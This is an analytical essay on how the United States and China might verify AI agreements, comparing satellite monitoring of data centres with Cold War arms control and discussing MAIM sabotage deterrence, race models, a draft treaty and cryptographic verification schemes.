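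According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work. The promise would be difficult to check from outside, since a satellite may be able to photograph a missile launch but can't show whether a person approved it.

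Researchers have gone further than the governments. Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They propose turning general safety goals into specific claims that each country could check through human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of computing infrastructure. They acknowledge that some of these methods are immature and that both governments would still have to find arrangements they could accept.

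Even an agreement that only required advance notice of large training runs would need some monitoring. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines the United States and China declaring any run above a set amount of compute and letting a joint body check the records. Each could continue developing AI but would be less likely to be surprised. Daley warns that the leading country might still refuse if it thought its lead could become permanent and that giving notice would help its rival catch up.

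### The proposal to watch and sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a much more hostile kind of monitoring. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argue that a country that built a vastly superior AI might be able to dominate its rivals or might lose control of the system, so those rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

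Under MAIM, each country would spy on the other's AI projects and threaten to disable any that became too dangerous. A country might begin with covert sabotage, such as having an insider damage a training run. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and eventually bomb the building. The authors think this threat already exists to some extent, because large AI projects are hard to protect. They want governments to make the threat more predictable by explaining what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also suggest that mutual inspections could reduce the risk of a mistaken attack.

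Critics doubt that governments would know enough to make such threats work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argued that a government might miss a real breakthrough or might attack because of a false alarm. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by three RAND analysts, pointed out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM threatens to attack first, based on what a rival might soon be able to do. A state could also make its project harder to attack by dispersing or protecting it.

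David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more sympathetic to deterrence, but thought it needed clearer limits. In *Refining MAIM* (2025) he argued that if governments waited until AI was rapidly improving itself, they might have too little time to respond. He thought they would need to agree on an earlier warning sign, even though it would be less reliable.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfect information or exact limits, and that critics had not offered a better alternative. They were right that nuclear deterrence has worked despite a good deal of uncertainty. But nuclear powers don't normally have to decide whether to attack a rival's laboratory based on what its scientists may soon discover. A threat to do that depends much more on good intelligence, which the rival would have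 strong reasons to withhold.

### Why a threatened state would hide

The calculation used earlier for satellites can show how a threat of sabotage changes the choice. In that example, a country valued its own monitoring at 10 a year, suffered harm of 6 from being watched, and would tolerate harm of up to 9 to keep the arrangement going. Suppose that being watched also raises the yearly chance of sabotage by *p*, and that sabotage would cost the country *L*. It will tolerate being watched only if:

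*h* + *pL* ≤ *δv*

If *L* is 40 and *p* is 10 per cent, the total harm is 10, so the country no longer tolerates the monitoring. Even a 7.5 per cent chance of sabotage would raise the harm to the most it would tolerate. These numbers are invented, but they show why a country that would otherwise accept being photographed might resist if the photographer had threatened to bomb the building.

The proposal's supporters could answer that watching a rival also becomes more valuable when its project is dangerous. If the value of monitoring in the example rises from 10 to 12, the country will tolerate harm of up to 10.8, and the arrangement holds again. A country with a harmless project would also want its rival to see that it was harmless, since secrecy might provoke an attack.

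But a country could try to show its rival one project and hide another. Without shooting down satellites or openly ending the arrangement, it can move chips to smaller sites, limit what its staff know, or keep its best model off any network that outsiders can reach. If the rival doesn't notice, the country keeps the benefits of monitoring the rival while avoiding some of the risk of sabotage.

As with arms inspections, the information needed to check an AI project would often help someone attack it. Daley notes that detailed records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. A spy who broke into a developer's computers to watch a training run might also be able to corrupt it.

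The Soviet Union could protect its missiles in silos and still let satellites count them. MAIM relies on AI projects staying vulnerable, so protecting them in the same way would weaken the threat meant to prevent a dangerous race.

Chip tracking has the same problem on a smaller scale. A buyer might tolerate a chip that reports its location, but has more reason to reject one that a foreign government could also switch off. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any monitoring device that can also be used for enforcement, for instance by requiring several parties to approve its use against a violator. That might reassure China more than an American promise not to use the switch, but China would also have to believe that the United States had no secret way to use it without the other parties' approval.

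## Could the same tacit bargain work for AI?

The United States and China could probably keep tolerating satellite pictures of each other's data centres, for much the same reasons that the superpowers tolerated pictures of missile silos. They are much less likely to accept spying inside each other's computer networks, which would reveal more but could also let the spy copy an AI model. The table compares the two cases.

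| Condition | Cold War | AI | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can watch | Both had photographic satellites from 1962 | The United States and China both have them, and anyone can buy pictures | Yes |
| Watching is hard to stop | A state had to attack the satellite or hide large objects | The same goes for large data centres, but a state can hide small ones and defend its networks | For large sites |
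| Watching shows what matters | Satellites counted launchers but not warheads | Satellites show roughly how much compute a site holds, but not its use or how good the models are | Partly |
| Watching does not hand over the thing watched | A photograph did not copy a missile | A photograph does not copy a model, but access to the weights does | For photographs |
| Watching does not help prepare an attack | It did help, though silos later gave some protection | It would help, and data centres have nothing like a silo | No |
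| Both governments can stay silent | Both said little officially until 1978 | Companies publish pictures, but governments need not comment | Mostly |
| Change is slow enough to catch | Missiles in silos took four to eight years to develop and deploy | Large data centres can take two years to build, but models can improve within months | For buildings |

The Cold War arrangement did not meet all these conditions either. But a data centre is more exposed than a missile in a silo, because its cooling equipment usually stands outside the building. A government that feared an attack would therefore have more reason to hide its data centres than Moscow had to hide its silos.

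Official silence may matter less now. Research groups already publish pictures of data centres, so neither government has to admit that its own satellites are looking. Public pictures could also help a government accuse a rival of cheating without revealing what its secret satellites can see, a problem NASA raised in 1969. The government could find a hidden site with its own satellite and point to a commercial picture of it. The drawback is that the accused government may find a published picture harder to ignore than a private complaint.

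### Photographs and break-ins

Under the condition used earlier for satellites, a state tolerates its rival's monitoring if *h* ≤ *δv*, where *h* is the yearly harm from being monitored, *v* is the yearly value of its own monitoring, and *δ* is the weight it gives next year. For pictures of data centres, *h* and *v* are probably both small. Suppose being photographed does 1 unit of harm, because it reveals little that the company has not advertised, and photographing the rival is worth 3 units. If *δ* is 0.9, the state will tolerate up to 2.7 units of harm, so it leaves the satellites alone.

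Spying inside networks raises both the harm a country suffers from being watched and the value of its own spying, but by different amounts for each country. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a developer could lose much of its lead to a spy even if the model's weights aren't stolen. The leading country has more to lose from such spying and less to learn. If it suffers harm of 20 and its own spying is worth 5, it will tolerate harm of only 4.5. For the country behind, the numbers might be reversed, and it would gladly let each side read the other's files, but the condition has to hold for both countries.

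Even this calculation makes tolerance look too likely. It assumes that a state can stop the watching only by attacking, and that it will lose its own monitoring when the rival retaliates. That was roughly true of satellites. But a state can keep intruders out by improving its own security, which leaves its spies in the rival's network untouched. If better security costs *d* a year, the state will put up with intrusion only if:

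*h* ≤ *d*

The value of a state's own spying no longer affects its decision about whether to improve security. Its rival can't punish it by improving security in return, because the rival would have done that anyway.

AI companies may not yet be able to keep a determined state out of their systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels. Companies therefore probably could not stop organised criminals, let alone a foreign intelligence service. If intrusion continues because companies cannot stop it, it will resemble the U-2 flights, which the Soviet Union endured only until it had a missile that could reach the planes.

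Rivals might try to settle on a limit, such as reading each other's training records but never copying weights. Schelling's work on tacit bargaining suggests that limits like this last when both sides can easily recognise them. Anyone with radar could tell a satellite from a spy plane, but a developer that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell which files the intruder came for, so it would not know whether the rival was respecting the limit.

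### Less time to catch a cheat

American analysts could overlook a Soviet missile site for a year and still have time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time rivals would have if they agreed to pause AI development. In the main example, the leading country is six months ahead, and both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. The gap between their models would look the same throughout the pause, but the later the follower secretly resumed work, the faster it would catch up with the paused leader, because it would have more chips. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

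Gan then asks when cheating would pay. Each country gets 2.5 from keeping the pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1 from an open race. If the rival catches the cheat in time, it resumes its own work and the cheat gets only 1. Let *p* be the chance of being caught in time. A country will keep the pause if:

2.5 ≥ *p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ 0.32.

So a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating in this example. But monitoring has to provide that chance in less and less time, which costs more. At the costs Gan assumes, the countries would no longer think monitoring worthwhile once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens in the nineteenth month. The agreement could last until about the thirty-second month if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much.

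Rivals with equal compute have even less time to reach an agreement. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short at the assumed costs. The opposite happened in 1972, when a freeze was easier to accept because the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles.

The payoffs are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. The model counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets it would expose. Including those secrets would probably shorten the agreement. A country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three at the minimum level of deterrence, so that level is a poor safeguard if one success could be catastrophic.

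However, the example does suggest a use for satellites. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only about 11 months. Slower growth should therefore give both countries longer to respond. A pause that also limited the construction of data centres would directly slow growth, and satellites detect construction better than they detect other AI activity.

### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

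Monitoring would also show each country how far ahead or behind it was, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this could make a race more dangerous. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams also feel some enmity, *e*, towards each other, and if *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

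These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give for two teams.

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (*μ* = 3, *e* = 1) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Skill matters little, lower enmity (*μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leader knows that its rival could overtake it by skimping on safety, so it skimps too. Its level of safety is its lead divided by *e*, capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When skill matters little and enmity is lower, full information can be safer, as the second row shows.

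Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, a state whose score is *k* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. If *m* is 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 wins about 95 per cent. In one example with high enmity, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that a state gains little by cutting corners even in a close race, while states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

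Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War, arguing that the United States built missiles quickly in the late 1950s because it could not see that it was ahead, and hurried its satellite programme after Sputnik because it could see that the race was close. However, the United States kept building missiles quickly after CORONA had shown that it was ahead, which weakens the first example.

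It is also uncertain how a country would react to learning that it was behind. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a simulated race took more risks when they fell behind. Governments may behave differently, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a country would calmly accept being behind.

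In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each competitor chooses its level of safety once and cannot make promises or respond to what a rival does, so the models leave out the main reason for monitoring an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can see each other stop, and they think their model may also apply to countries. If each firm learns immediately when its rival stops, both can stop before the technology becomes too dangerous, because each knows that the other will follow. If the news travels slowly, both may race until there is a disaster. Faster news can also do harm when the firms only partly trust each other, because each may then prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

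In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can improve its models in private for some time before releasing them, because the firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

These results suggest that knowing whether a rival has stopped is safer than knowing exactly how far ahead it is. Satellites can show roughly how much compute a rival has, which is a clue to its position in the race, but they can't show whether it has stopped training.

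### Writing the protection down

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give AI monitoring the same kind of legal protection that satellites gained in 1972. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Countries would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored site.

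Article X borrows its language from the ABM Treaty. Each country would use its national technical means in accordance with international law, would not interfere with those of others, and would not use "deliberate concealment measures" to impede them. The draft's notes describe national technical means as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. They do not mention breaking into networks, and the clause would make little sense if it covered that, because a company that encrypted its files or locked out an intruder could then be guilty of deliberate concealment. Every developer has to do these things to keep criminals out.

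Scher and colleagues do not expect national technical means to detect every dangerous violation. They would also protect informers and offer them asylum, and allow up to 20 inspections of suspected sites in each country every year. The country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But an inspection would need the consensus of a council that includes the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on what it could see for itself.

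The draft also gives countries a strong reason to fear being watched. Under Article XII, a country with credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The other members would agree not to treat this as provocation. Gathering chips in a few declared sites would make them easier to watch and to disable. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty set limits on the use of force. The ABM Treaty had no such provision. When the United States discovered the illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, the treaty allowed it only to complain or withdraw.

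*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford University, examined which agreements countries could check and how. It deliberately assumed unfavourable conditions, including rapid improvements in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. It concluded that states could already check agreements to pool AI resources for a shared purpose, but not yet rules about what data centres compute. Checking those rules might become possible after about five years of serious effort, while detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to check.

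Harack and colleagues think satellites and intelligence operations can still reveal the broad outline of a rival's compute and power supplies, and help to check that its declarations are complete, but consider them "of limited use" for monitoring computations. Hackers and spies can discover important facts, but are unlikely to provide reliable, continuous access to everything that runs in a rival's data centres.

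Harack and colleagues would instead have the watched country prove what its computers had done without revealing its secrets. Its data centre would produce a short code for each piece of data and software it used. The code would reveal nothing about the contents, but would no longer match if anyone altered them. The country would then send the material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the material matched the codes, test whether the work had followed the rules, and release only the result of these checks.

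Some AI chips already have features that could produce such codes. Separate equipment on the data centre's network could also produce them, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install it in as little as several months. In either case, inspectors would have to examine the hardware and keep watching it. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that would need physical access but no access to code. It would restrict the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that the chips could still be used to answer users' questions but could not be used efficiently in a large training run.

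Daley is more doubtful that technology can resolve the conflict between openness and secrecy. Unlike a missile silo, a data centre may serve ordinary customers, scientists and intelligence agencies at the same time, so records that prove compliance may also reveal unrelated secrets. Better analysis, perhaps using AI, would help a monitor find violations but also extract those secrets. A country might then provide less data, leaving its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

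Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from all other information and let the watched country check what leaves the building. The neutral data centre attempts this. But Daley notes that researchers have so far shown how to limit leaks of other information only in six narrow tasks, and not against a hostile state. Daley wants the two countries to start testing methods together before negotiations harden their positions. Scientists spent two decades on similar preparations for the 1996 nuclear test ban, far longer than Daley thinks AI allows.

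Even good tests would not settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much risk to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a scientific calculation. Opponents of an AI agreement could always describe another way to cheat and demand stricter checks.

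### A first agreement without inspectors

Two rivals could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting only what they can already see. In 1972 negotiators limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. A first AI agreement could require each country to declare every data centre above 100 megawatts, or cap their total capacity, without regulating what the computers did. Epoch AI's estimates of data centres' power are usually within a factor of 1.4. A government whose estimates were no better could allow for the error by questioning only undeclared sites that seemed to exceed 140 megawatts.

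A country would struggle to hide many sites of that size. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to conceal, and that intelligence services could probably find ones with about 10,000. A secret programme would also need parts from a few suppliers. Belfield reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas export-controlled nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. A country that cheated on a large scale would therefore risk leaving evidence in shipping and purchase records as well as on the ground.

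Such an agreement would expose few new secrets, because both countries can already photograph the sites. It could work without catching every violation, if a moderate chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. It could also lead to more intrusive checks. The superpowers relied on their own satellites in 1972 and accepted inspectors fifteen years later, when they wanted to ban missiles that satellites could not monitor well enough.

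The 1972 Interim Agreement also supports the case against relying on satellites. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was already deploying missiles with several warheads. AI developers could get around a limit on data centres more quickly, by training better models in the permitted ones with better data and methods. A country could also spread its training across small sites. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find groups of 1,000 chips, and think groups of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

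Late discovery would matter more with AI than it did with missiles. The Soviet Union could dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar six years after American analysts found it, but nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of a model. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts the satellites that check nuclear agreements with the lack of any comparable way to detect harmful AI before it does damage.

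These objections rule out satellites as the main way to check a limit on training, but satellites could still be the main way to check a limit on large data centres. That limit could slow the growth of compute, which would give both countries more time to notice a secret project and respond, though it would not stop either from building a dangerous model.
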